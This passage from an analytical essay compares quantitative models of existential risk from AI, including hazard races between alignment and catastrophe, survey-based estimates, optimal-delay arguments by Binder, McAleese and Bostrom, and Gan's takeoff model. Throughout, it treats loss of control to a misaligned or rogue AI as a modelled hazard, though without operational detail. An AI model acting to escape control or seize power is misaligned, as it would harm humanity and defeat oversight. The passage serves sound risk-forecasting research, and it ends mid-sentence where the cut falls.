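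The other problem is that the dates come from different people. Suppose the survey had two respondents. One expects fast progress, with catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2045. The other expects catastrophe in 2070 and alignment in 2075. Both are sure that catastrophe comes first. If the simulation draws the two dates separately, as the method in the earlier essay does with its parameters, a quarter of the runs pair catastrophe in 2070 with alignment in 2045. Alignment then comes first, which neither respondent thinks is possible. Some of the fall from 9.8 to 6.7 percent could be an artefact of drawing the dates separately, and the artefact would be larger if a common cause, such as the growth of compute, drives both dates.

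### When delay helps

Bates also fixed the date at which AI is invented. Moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe. Taken literally, the model implies that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, though Bates doubts that the model is good enough to be taken literally.

A two-hazard model shows where the halving comes from. Let alignment arrive at a constant rate of s per year from now on. Catastrophe has hazard rate a, but only once AI exists, T years from now. For catastrophe to come first, alignment must fail to arrive in those T years and then lose the race that follows:

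P(catastrophe first) = e^(−sT) × a/(a + s)

Delay affects only the first factor. For 46 years of delay to halve the risk, s must be ln 2/46, or 1.5 percent a year. The survey implies a similar rate. If alignment had a 50 percent chance of arriving between 2022 and 2060, its rate would be 1.8 percent a year, and 46 years of delay would leave 43 percent of the risk. So the benefit of delay follows almost directly from the assumption that alignment research progresses with calendar time, whether or not anyone has built AI.

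If the rates of alignment and catastrophe grow with compute by the same factor, their ratio stays constant, as it did for two proportional hazards, so delay has no effect on which is likely to come first. The table shows the chance that catastrophe comes first, with no deadline, under the two assumptions and one in between. At today's compute, the invented rates are 2 percent a year for catastrophe and 4 percent a year for alignment. Catastrophe's rate is proportional to compute in all three cases.

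| Growth of compute per year | Alignment rate proportional to compute | Alignment rate grows with the square root of compute | Alignment rate constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 33% | 70% | 90% |
| 2× | 33% | 63% | 84% |
| 1.1× | 33% | 44% | 57% |
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Slowing compute growth from quadrupling each year to 10 percent a year cuts the risk by 33 percentage points if alignment progress depends on calendar time, but has no effect on the risk if progress depends on compute. If the rate of solving alignment were proportional to compute and the rate of catastrophe grew only with its square root, slowing from quadrupling to doubling would even raise the risk, from 12 to 15 percent. In the first column, slower growth can still make catastrophe less likely before a fixed deadline such as 2070, but only by postponing it.

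Which column is closest to the truth depends on what alignment research needs. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) asks whether researchers can divide the problems among themselves or have to solve them one after another. If the work has to happen in sequence, that supports tying the alignment rate to calendar time. He also thinks that much of the work has to be done before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one for long enough. On this view, we cannot simply wait for more compute to raise the model's alignment rate. Gan's model of a pause also supports using calendar time, since each year of safety research in it lowers later hazards.

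There are also good reasons to expect the opposite. Researchers learn about AI systems by experimenting on them, and more capable systems may be better subjects and assistants. Carlsmith notes that the date of advanced AI can matter because it affects how much today's systems reveal about future risks. Bates admits that the limiting factor might be money or expertise instead of time. If it is money, and AI companies pay for most of the research, the pace of research might follow the growth of the industry, and therefore of compute. The middle column seems the safest guess, since some of the work needs better systems and some needs years of thought, but nobody has measured the exponent.

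Bates's other main caveat is that the model assumes alignment arrives all at once. In an exploratory version, the danger also ends if somebody develops a test that reveals whether a system is aligned before anyone exposes it to dangerous situations. The idea is that governments could then ban unsafe systems while they still had the power to. This change lowered the estimated risk considerably, and Bates guesses that a plausible multi-step account of alignment could halve it again.

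More steps make the world safer if each removes some of the danger, as the test would, but they make early success less likely if none helps until all are complete. Suppose alignment takes 25 years on average. If it is a single discovery with a constant rate, it has a 33 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If it takes two discoveries in sequence, averaging 12.5 years each, the chance is 19 percent. With five discoveries averaging five years each, it is 5 percent.

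Bates concedes that Carlsmith's version handles several of these problems better, because Carlsmith makes no claim about what limits alignment or how many steps alignment has. Carlsmith also asked a rougher question, whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk at all, and an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough to answer it. A forecaster who wants to estimate the effect of a delay needs dates and some theory of what makes alignment happen.

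### Varying the numbers instead of the structure

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* keeps Carlsmith's structure and examines what happens when nobody knows the right numbers to put into it. Bates searched online forums for models that listed the steps to catastrophe with a probability for each, and found eleven: Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put other numbers into the same steps.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when there ought to be many. Each simulation picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps after the invention of AI, then multiplies the six answers. Bates ran 5,000 simulations. The headline result is 1.6 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the averages. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of the simulations and 50 percent or more in about 5 percent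 of them.

The results cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the product small, and no high answer can offset it. For example, four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent does not change the product.

This is a fair description of how the products are spread out, but 1.6 percent is a geometric mean calculated from odds, not the probability of catastrophe. A geometric mean gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does. If we are equally likely to live in a world with a 1 percent risk and one with a 49 percent risk, the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the ordinary average of the two. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9 percent.

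If the answers to different steps are drawn independently, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, apart from random noise. Accounting for uncertainty about the numbers therefore can't bring 18.7 percent down to 1.6 percent. It can only show that 18.7 percent is an average of many small risks and a few very large ones. Bates calls the simple average misleading for this reason, and wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the world is a dangerous one. That advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the 1.6 percent figure. The race model does change the average, because it adds ways for the danger to end.

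Drawing the answer to each step separately can also make the estimate too low when respondents' answers are correlated. Suppose one respondent gives 90 percent for all six steps and another gives 30 percent. Their own products are 53 percent and 0.07 percent, which average 26.6 percent. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 4.7 percent, because most of the mixtures contain several low answers. The same effect may appear in the survey. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from the separate steps. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. People may be bad at multiplying in their heads, but the same gap would appear if worried respondents tended to worry about every step. Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to correlated answers.

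The contest judges gave the essay a third prize of $25,000. Open Philanthropy says the judges don't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Does multiplying favour low answers?

A more basic complaint is that a chain of steps makes catastrophe look unlikely, because the model counts the world as safe unless six things all go wrong. Soares thinks many things have to go right for us to avoid catastrophe. Some leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the organisation's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent.

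With single numbers, an analyst can break either catastrophe or survival into steps without changing the result, since a 5 percent probability of catastrophe means a 95 percent probability of survival. But people rarely work out all the numbers and check them against each other. Someone who gives each of six steps a moderate-sounding 60 percent gets 4.7 percent for the outcome at the end of the chain, which is catastrophe in Carlsmith's version and survival in Soares's. Spread-out answers sharpen the contrast because they push the typical probability of that outcome towards zero in both versions.

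Critics call one form of this mistake the multi-stage fallacy. A forecaster splits a claim into many stages, gives each a middling probability and fails to imagine how much the earlier stages would have changed the world. For example, if AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage on purpose, humanity's defences are probably worse than they seem today, and the fifth step should get a higher probability than it would on its own. Carlsmith warns about this in his report and includes an appendix with shorter versions of the argument.

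Soares tried one of the shorter versions in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and the result suggests that the structure matters less than the complaint implies. He gives the three steps 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent, while Carlsmith gets about 5. To reach 77 percent in six steps, Soares would need to average almost 96 percent per step. Numbers that high are harder to put forward seriously, but they would express the same opinion, and most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from a disagreement about AI.

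Even so, Soares's answer depends heavily on timing. Of the 23 percentage points he leaves for survival, 15 come from the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070, and he says most of the hope comes from having more time than he expects. When Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, Soares replied that the odds would be much better. He evidently thinks that more time makes alignment, or at least some other way to avoid catastrophe, more likely.

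Soares also sees that his list is open to the reverse objection, since the things that have to go right are correlated. A civilisation able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each of six problems has a 95 percent chance of being solved, and otherwise each has a 30 percent chance. Multiplying the average chances gives a 0.2 percent chance of survival. Taking the two cases separately gives 7.4 percent, about thirty times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the case where humanity is competent. Soares therefore says that no number of extra problems can push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He doesn't think that chance is large, and he cites the response to COVID-19 as evidence.

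Soares's list is also incomplete. One commenter on the post pointed out that it assumes an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise. Carlsmith's list instead leaves out some paths to catastrophe, such as the cases Soares mentions in which people accidentally deploy a dangerous system that was never attractive to deploy.

A race has the advantage of needing no default outcome. Each extra route to catastrophe or safety adds its hazard to that side. If the hazard of catastrophe is 2 percent a year and that of alignment is 4 percent, and both grow with the same compute, catastrophe comes first a third of the time. If accidental deployment adds another 1 percent to catastrophe's side, the share rises to three sevenths, or 43 percent. If a ban on dangerous systems then becomes possible and adds 2 percent to the side of safety, the share falls back to a third.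 Leaving a route out gives it a hazard of zero, and Bates's version leaves out at least one important kind of route. According to *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Carlsmith's structure implicitly covers only one AGI, the one that comes closest to causing a catastrophe. If containing the first dangerous system does nothing to contain the next, each new one should add its own hazard to catastrophe's side.

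## AI catastrophe against catastrophes that do not depend on compute

Bates's race had to allow for disasters unrelated to AI, many of which do not become more likely as companies install more chips. A is still a permanent loss of control over AI, but B is now a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a natural pandemic, bad enough to end AI development. A's hazard grows with compute while B's stays constant, so B's exponent in the earlier power-law model is zero. The hazards are again invented, except those taken from named sources.

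### Why today's odds mislead

Suppose both hazards are 0.1 percent a year today, and A's quadruples every year while B's stays constant. B then comes first in about 0.5 percent of cases, although a forecaster who went by today's ratio would say 50 percent. B's share of the total hazard falls to 20 percent after one year and to 0.1 percent after five, when A's hazard reaches about 100 percent a year. B's share is large only in the first year or two, when a catastrophe of either kind is very unlikely.

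To derive this, write A's hazard as a·e^(rt), where r is the continuous growth rate, and B's as b. The first-event formula then gives:

P(B first) = ∫₀^∞ b · e^(−bt) · e^(−(a/r)(e^(rt) − 1)) dt

Substituting x = (a/r)·e^(rt) and writing q for a/r turns this into:

P(B first) = (b/r) · e^q · q^(b/r) · Γ(−b/r, q)

Γ(s, q) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the area under x^(s−1)·e^(−x) to the right of q. Many spreadsheets can't evaluate it for a negative s, but there is a shortcut when b is small. B comes first if it happens during the wait for A, and the chance of that is roughly B's hazard times the length of the wait:

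P(B first) ≈ b × (average wait for A)

average wait for A ≈ (ln(r/a) − 0.577)/r

The second line holds only when a is much smaller than r. In the example, r is 1.386 and the average wait is 4.8 years, so the probability that B comes first is 0.1 percent × 4.8, or 0.48 percent. The exact formula gives the same figure to two decimal places.

The value of a has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. Cutting A's hazard to a tenth lengthens the wait by 1.7 years and raises the chance that B comes first to 0.65 percent. The growth rate of A's hazard has more effect. B comes first in 0.9 percent of cases if that hazard doubles every year and in 4.1 percent if it grows by 10 percent a year. B's share also depends on the deadline, at 32 percent of catastrophes in the first year and 6 percent of those in the first three years.

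The 0.5 percent figure also depends on A's hazard growing without limit. If it levelled off at 10 percent a year, B would come first in 1.2 percent of cases, and if it levelled off at 1 percent a year, in 9 percent. A forecaster who gives a 5 percent chance that AI can never cause such a catastrophe has to raise the answer from 0.5 to about 5.5 percent, because in those worlds only B can come first.

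### When advanced AI can arrive safely

The model so far also assumes that both risks continue until one of the catastrophes happens. But developers might first build advanced AI that stays under control and can prevent both catastrophes. The table adds a hazard rate for this third event and leaves the other two rates unchanged.

| Hazard of safe arrival | B first | A first | Safe arrival first | B's share of catastrophes |
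|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48% | 99.5% | – | 0.5% |
| 5% a year, constant | 0.42% | 78.4% | 21.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.9% a year today, growing with compute | 0.32% | 10.0% | 89.7% | 3% |
| 9.9% a year today, growing with compute | 0.16% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 14% |

A constant hazard of safe arrival barely changes B's share of the catastrophes, because A's hazard soon outgrows it. If the hazard of safe arrival grows as fast as A's, B becomes less likely because it has less time to happen. But B makes up a larger share of the remaining catastrophes, because the safe outcome removes far more of A's probability than of B's. Someone confident that advanced AI will go well should therefore expect a surprisingly large part of the remaining risk to come from sources other than AI.

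In the third row, advanced AI has a 90 percent chance of arriving safely, no matter when it arrives. If compute grew by 10 percent a year instead of quadrupling, the total risk of catastrophe would rise from 10.3 to 11.8 percent, because the world would be exposed to B for longer. Delay can reduce the total risk only if it improves the odds of a safe arrival.

### What a year of delay buys

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out when the improvement is worth the wait. Let R be the chance that superintelligent AI destroys humanity if people deploy it at time T, and let b be the constant hazard of every other kind of extinction. A successful deployment ends all of these dangers. The chance that humanity comes through is then:

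P(success) = e^(−bT) × (1 − R)

Waiting helps as long as the proportional growth rate of 1 − R exceeds b. If research shrinks R at a continuous rate g, the best time to deploy is when R has fallen to b/(b + g), which is a risk of about 1 percent if b is 0.1 percent a year and g is 10 percent a year. Because a constant hazard makes extinction certain in the end, it is eventually right in this model to deploy even a very dangerous system.

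Binder points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and that they face a higher hazard than humanity does. A government that put its chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war at 1 percent a year would accept a 9 percent risk from AI. Sharing safety techniques could then backfire. If a new technique cut the risk from 15 to 8 percent, this government would deploy its AI at once, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1 percent.

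McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, quantifies the same trade-off. He distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a single transition such as the creation of the first superintelligence. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all other existential risks, so delaying it would prolong exposure to them.

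For the size of the other risks, McAleese relies on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord's estimates for the chance of an existential catastrophe per century are about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Together these come to about 0.003 percent a year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. On those figures a year's delay removes some 300 times as much risk as it adds. He concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could postpone superintelligence for a thousand years without much accumulated risk. (The total over that time would be about 3 percent.)

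The harder comparison is with new technologies other than AI. Ord puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30 and other man-made dangers at 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8 percent, compared with his 10 percent for AI. The best argument for hurrying is that if superintelligence comes first, humanity faces only the risk from AI, but if it comes last, humanity has to survive the other technologies as well. McAleese replies that hurrying also shortens the time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He would prefer to slow all the dangerous technologies together and speed up the protective ones, so that delaying AI would not increase exposure to the other dangers.

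McAleese names no best arrival date. He favours delay if the risk from other technologies is fairly low or falling, and thinks acceleration might be better if that risk is growing or exceeds the risk from AI. But comparing the two totals can mislead, because the choice depends on how much a year of delay changes each one. Spread evenly over a century, the 8 percent comes to about 0.09 percent a year, far below the percentage point that a year of research removes from the AI risk. Taken literally, his numbers imply that it is best to wait 50 years, until 2072, when the risk from AI reaches zero. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would then be 95.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch. At a 50 percent AI risk, the other hazards would have to exceed 2 percent a year for an immediate launch to be better.

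The result depends most on the assumption that research removes a steady one percentage point of risk each year. If research instead removed 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, the first year's gain would be the same, but Binder's rule would recommend waiting about 120 years. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, but argues that existential risks differ so much in size that even rough figures are enough to compare them. This argument supports his conclusion about asteroids well, but is weaker for engineered pandemics, where the totals are almost equal and the risk may come in a burst when a technology spreads.

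### Counting ordinary deaths

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses nearly the same mathematics as Binder but arrives at much shorter delays, mainly because his constant hazard is ordinary mortality. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, which gives a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year. He also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, and that after a successful one, medicine developed by superintelligence lowers the hazard to 1/1,400 a year, about the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries.

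Ordinary deaths do not compete with AI catastrophe in the way a nuclear war does, because AI development continues when somebody dies. But a person who dies of an ordinary cause can no longer die in an AI catastrophe. If the hazard of AI catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent a year and quadruples every year, someone with a constant 2.5 percent annual hazard of ordinary death has an 11 percent chance of dying from an ordinary cause before the catastrophe happens.

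Bostrom maximises the expected remaining life-years of people who already exist. If the only options are to launch immediately or never, and people would live another 1,400 years after a successful launch but 40 without one, a launch with risk x is worth it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. This allows a risk of up to 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on how many years success adds, and would fall to 33 percent if it added only 20.

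With the option of waiting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are mortality before and after a successful launch and r is the continuous rate at which research shrinks the risk. Except for m₁, which is tiny, this is Binder's rule. The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that the recommended wait does not simply lengthen as research slows. For a launch that would have a 50 percent risk today, it is:

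| Reduction of the remaining risk per year | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| 0% or 1% | Immediately |
| 10% | After 9.4 years |
| 50% | After 3.9 years |
| 90% | After 1.7 years |
| 99% | After 11.9 months |

The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and if it is very fast, the risk soon falls low enough to stop waiting. A higher initial risk also justifies a longer wait. At 10 percent progress a year, an initial risk of 20 percent justifies waiting eight months, while one of 80 percent justifies waiting almost 14 years.

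Other assumptions shift these dates but don't change the pattern much. Valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Bostrom then adds risk aversion, meaning that a person values an extra year less when their life is already longer, and the wait rises to 8.4 years. The risk at launch is still 20.6 percent, far above what Binder's example would allow.

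Bostrom prefers reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the real system to study. In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25 percent a year for one year, and more slowly after that. The recommended pause is often 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is exactly when the first or second period ends, so the advice to pause briefly follows closely from the assumed burst of progress.

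The constant 2.5 percent hazard is more questionable than the later refinements. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which in a population of about 8.3 billion is a death rate of roughly 0.75 percent a year. A constant hazard of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifetime but more than three times the actual number of deaths in the near future, because real mortality is low for most people now and rises steeply as they age. For short delays, the near-term death rate is the one that matters. The next table shows what different background hazards imply when AI risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

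| Background hazard | Rate per year | AI risk at the best launch time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, environmental damage and natural risks, as in McAleese | 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years |
| All other extinction risks, as in Binder's example | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Current world death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 20 years |
| Mortality in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |

The first two rows are for maximising humanity's chance of survival, and the last two are for maximising life-years for people now alive. The 20-year figure is somewhat too high, because the existing population's death rate will rise as it ages, but correcting the mortality assumption still nearly doubles Bostrom's wait.

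The rows differ mostly in the values they assume. Bostrom planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but set it aside. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. In reply to a different criticism, Bostrom said he would not argue that his is the correct moral stance, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view. He also cautions in the paper that it supports no particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

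### Where a constant hazard comes from

Ord's figures are one person's judgments. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt instead uses history to estimate the hazard of catastrophes unrelated to AI. His blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* draws on Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 a year. He finds that the frequency of larger events is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so events that kill 10 percent have a rate of about 0.002 a year, or one every five centuries.

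If B's hazard in the first example were 0.2 percent a year, B would come first in about 1 percent of cases rather than 0.5 percent. But a death toll is only a rough guide to whether a catastrophe would end AI development. A famine that killed a tenth of humanity might leave every data centre running, and a war that destroyed the main chip factories might stop progress with far fewer deaths. A 10 percent loss is also not extinction. The data include no event that killed everyone, so nothing supports extending Steinhardt's pattern that far. Doing so would give 0.02 percent a year, about seven times the total that McAleese uses for state risks.

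An estimate based on eleven events also has a wide margin of error. If the events occurred independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval for that rate is about 1 to 4 percent a year.

It is harder to judge whether the rate is constant. Steinhardt ran two statistical tests on a larger set of events from 1500 to 1900, grouped by decade, that each killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. Neither test could reject a constant rate, but with so few events per decade, they could easily miss a change. The rate looks less constant in the 20th century. The first half had nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics of that size, and the second half had one of each. If the events were independent and equally likely to fall in either half, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of 0.4 percent. They were not fully independent, since wars cause famines, but better food production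 has probably made large famines rarer. Steinhardt is less sure about wars, because he attributes their decline to American dominance, which may be ending.

A modeller could reasonably assume a constant hazard rate for asteroid impacts over any period relevant to AI. Assuming one for nuclear war would mainly reflect not knowing whether the hazard will rise or fall.

### When AI raises the other hazards

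AI may also contribute to the catastrophes treated as independent of compute. Steinhardt notes that many historical catastrophes had several causes. The Black Death struck a Europe already weakened by famine, and political unrest over famine helped to start the Taiping Rebellion. He worries that AI could become another such cause by disrupting the economy, which might lead to political turmoil. Bostrom expects that systems slightly short of AGI could make the world more dangerous by spreading the ability to make bioweapons, enabling swarms of autonomous drones or raising the stakes between rival states enough to start a major war.

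Even a weak link to AI can greatly change the result for a constant hazard. In the first example, both hazards start at 0.1 percent a year. If a tenth of B's hazard comes from AI and quadruples every year along with A's, B comes first in 9.5 percent of cases instead of 0.5, because the growing part of B's hazard soon exceeds the constant part. If only a hundredth of B's hazard grew this way, B would come first in 1.5 percent of cases, still three times the original figure. How fast the growing part grows matters as much as its size. If the tenth grew with the square root of compute, B would come first in 0.9 percent of cases.

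The forecaster has to classify each catastrophe by asking whether it would become more likely if compute increased tenfold and nothing else changed. A nuclear war that starts because two governments fear losing a race to superintelligence belongs with the hazards that grow with compute, even though nuclear weapons need no AI. Sorting catastrophes by the weapon or pathogen involved will therefore put some of them in the wrong group.

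Rising background hazards also shorten the best delay, though the effect is moderate in Bostrom's model. In one scenario, AGI becomes available after five years, during which research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. If mortality then doubles, the recommended pause falls from 3 years to 1.3 for an initial AI risk of 80 percent, and stays at 1.3 years for an initial risk of 50 percent. If an anti-ageing treatment instead arrives before AGI is deployed and mortality drops to 1/1,400, the pause for an initial risk of 50 percent lengthens to about six years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in mortality is more likely than a sudden fall, since new medicines need long trials before they can save many lives.

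## Risk from running AI systems and risk from advancing them

Whether a delay makes AI safer depends partly on where the danger comes from. If it comes from having powerful systems in use, every extra month at a given level of capability adds risk. But the length of the delay may not matter if the danger comes from training systems stronger than any before them, because developers eventually take the same steps. McAleese's distinction between state risks and step risks therefore applies within AI development as well as to the arrival of superintelligence.

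State hazard is the risk that accumulates while AI systems of a given capability are in use. A deployed system may act against its developers' intentions, or someone may misuse it, and each month of use adds another chance for either to happen. Step hazard is the risk added by each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

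### Adding up risk by capability instead of by date

Let F be capability, on a scale from 0 at the start of the dangerous period to 1 at its end. Let h(F) be the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Capability rises at the rate dF/dt, so the total hazard per month is:

hazard rate = h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt

To get the cumulative hazard H, we can add this rate up over capability instead of over time, since the world passes through every level between 0 and 1. A small gain dF takes a time of (dt/dF) · dF, which gives:

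H = ∫₀¹ h(F) · (dt/dF) dF + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF

In the first integral, dt/dF is the time spent per unit of capability, so the state part grows when progress slows. Speed cancels out of the second integral because slower progress lowers the step hazard per month but adds months in the same proportion.

Two earlier examples each had only one kind of hazard. One had only state hazard, which was proportional to compute and ended at 64 times today's level, so slower growth raised the risk. In the other, each doubling of compute carried the same risk. Because this was all step hazard, the growth rate affected only when a catastrophe might occur.

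Suppose the total risk is 75 percent, a cumulative hazard of 1.386 split equally between state hazard and step hazard. The table shows what happens if developers spend more or less time at every level while protection at each level stays the same.

| Time at every level | State part of H | Step part of H | Chance of catastrophe | State share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.347 | 0.693 | 64.6% | 33% |
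| Unchanged | 0.693 | 0.693 | 75% | 50% |
| Double | 1.386 | 0.693 | 87.5% | 67% |
| Fourfold | 2.773 | 0.693 | 96.9% | 80% |

Even instant progress would leave a 50 percent risk, all of it from the steps.

The cause share in the last column changes with the speed of development. Suppose that a loss of control, A, can happen only when companies train a stronger model, and that a pandemic, B, can come only from people misusing models already in use. At the original speed, each has a 37.5 percent probability of happening first. If developers take twice as long over every level, B's probability rises to 58.3 percent and A's falls to 29.2 percent. A's probability falls only because B has more time to happen before it, since training is no safer than before.

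The step part is independent of speed only if step hazard per month is exactly proportional to speed. It might grow faster than speed, for example if companies skipped tests when rushing. If it grew with the square of speed, doubling the time at every level would halve the step part. In the example, the total would then be 1.386 + 0.347 = 1.733, a risk of 82.3 percent. Halving the time would give the same total, because the time part would halve and the step part would double, so the original speed would happen to be the safest.

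### Why faster progress might make the long run safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same change of variable to technology as a whole. Its first model includes only state hazard, meaning that the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time depends on the level of technology. This chance is always positive and can rise or fall as technology advances. An advance might raise it by making pathogens easier to engineer, or lower it by making it easier to detect new diseases and develop vaccines.

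Over an unlimited future, survival is possible only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. Any hazard that stays above some fixed positive level, such as the constant hazard in Binder's model, makes catastrophe certain eventually. The hazard therefore has to fall towards zero, and a decline in proportion to 1/t is too slow because the area under the curve is still infinite.

In this model, if advanced technology never brings the hazard down far enough, catastrophe is certain, and a burst of faster progress cannot make it more likely. If technology does bring the hazard down far enough, faster progress shortens the time spent at every dangerous level and raises the chance of survival. Stopping progress for good is the worst option because it freezes the hazard at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returned the world to its state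 in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

Faster progress can look dangerous to the people living through it even when it lowers the total risk. As an invented example, suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year for 20 years, then 1 percent a year for 50 years, and negligible after that. The total risk is 40.5 percent. If all progress happens twice as fast, each period lasts half as long, and the total risk falls to 22.9 percent. But the risk in the first 20 years rises from 2 to 10.4 percent, because the more dangerous period starts after 10 years instead of 20.

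The first model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this hope may seem naive if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, and they look for a reason in economic policy. In their second model, technology A (a level here, not a catastrophe) sets the most that people could consume, and a planner chooses the fraction x of it that they actually consume. The remainder is the price of safety, such as bans on risky production or spending on pandemic detection. The hazard is:

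hazard = constant × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if x stays fixed. But suppose α = 1 and β = 2, and the planner halves x when technology doubles. Consumption, A · x, is unchanged, and the hazard halves, since 2 × ¼ = ½. A society with improving technology can therefore become safer without consuming less than before. If it kept consumption constant while technology grew at 2 percent a year, a hazard that began at 0.1 percent a year would add up to 0.05 over the entire future, a 4.9 percent risk of catastrophe.

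A real society would want to spend some of its growth on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner spends enough to eventually lower the hazard rate if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Early on, people are poor and accept new risks in exchange for growth. Later they have more to lose and benefit less from extra consumption, so the hazard rate rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", and it resembles earlier models in which pollution rises and then falls with economic development. Expecting faster growth also lowers risk immediately, because a more valuable future justifies more caution today.

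They reach a weaker conclusion about step hazard, which they call transition risk. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner changes only the date of any disaster. Stopping before the most dangerous experiments would lower the risk. Without a policy response, acceleration could raise or lower this kind of risk. A policy response widens the range of conditions in which acceleration helps, at least in their model.

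Their optimism about acceleration applies when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In their own counterexample, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)^(−2), that improves on a fixed schedule. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is 2 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is eventually certain, with a 17 percent chance in the first century.

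Faster AI development looks more like this counterexample than like balanced growth. Doubling a company's training compute doesn't double the speed at which governments write laws or hospitals prepare for pandemics. As with alignment research in the race model, better AI is likely to speed up only part of this work, so the general argument for faster growth doesn't settle whether AI companies should go faster.

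### Dividing the hazard by safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan models this trade-off in four papers from 2026, using the same equations in each. They cover a takeoff period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering (F = 0) and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything (F = 1). With loss of control as the catastrophe and r for the continuous growth rate of compute, as before, the equations are:

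compute: K = K₀ · e^(rt)

capability: dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^½

safety knowledge: dS/dt = σ · y(s)

hazard per month: [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Compute doubles every six months. A company uses a fraction x of it for capability research, a fraction s for safety research and the rest for customers. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. AI also helps to build its successors, and the factor φ(F), which represents this help, rises tenfold over the takeoff. Compute grows eightfold over the same period, so progress is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

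Safety knowledge, S, divides both state and step hazard by e^S, so adding 0.693 to S halves them at every later level of capability. The rate of learning, y, rises with the share of compute that goes to safety, but with strongly diminishing returns. The value of y is 1 when the share is 5 percent and only 2.74 when all compute goes to safety. Half of the learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns from watching its deployed models.

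Written as an integral over capability, the cumulative hazard is now:

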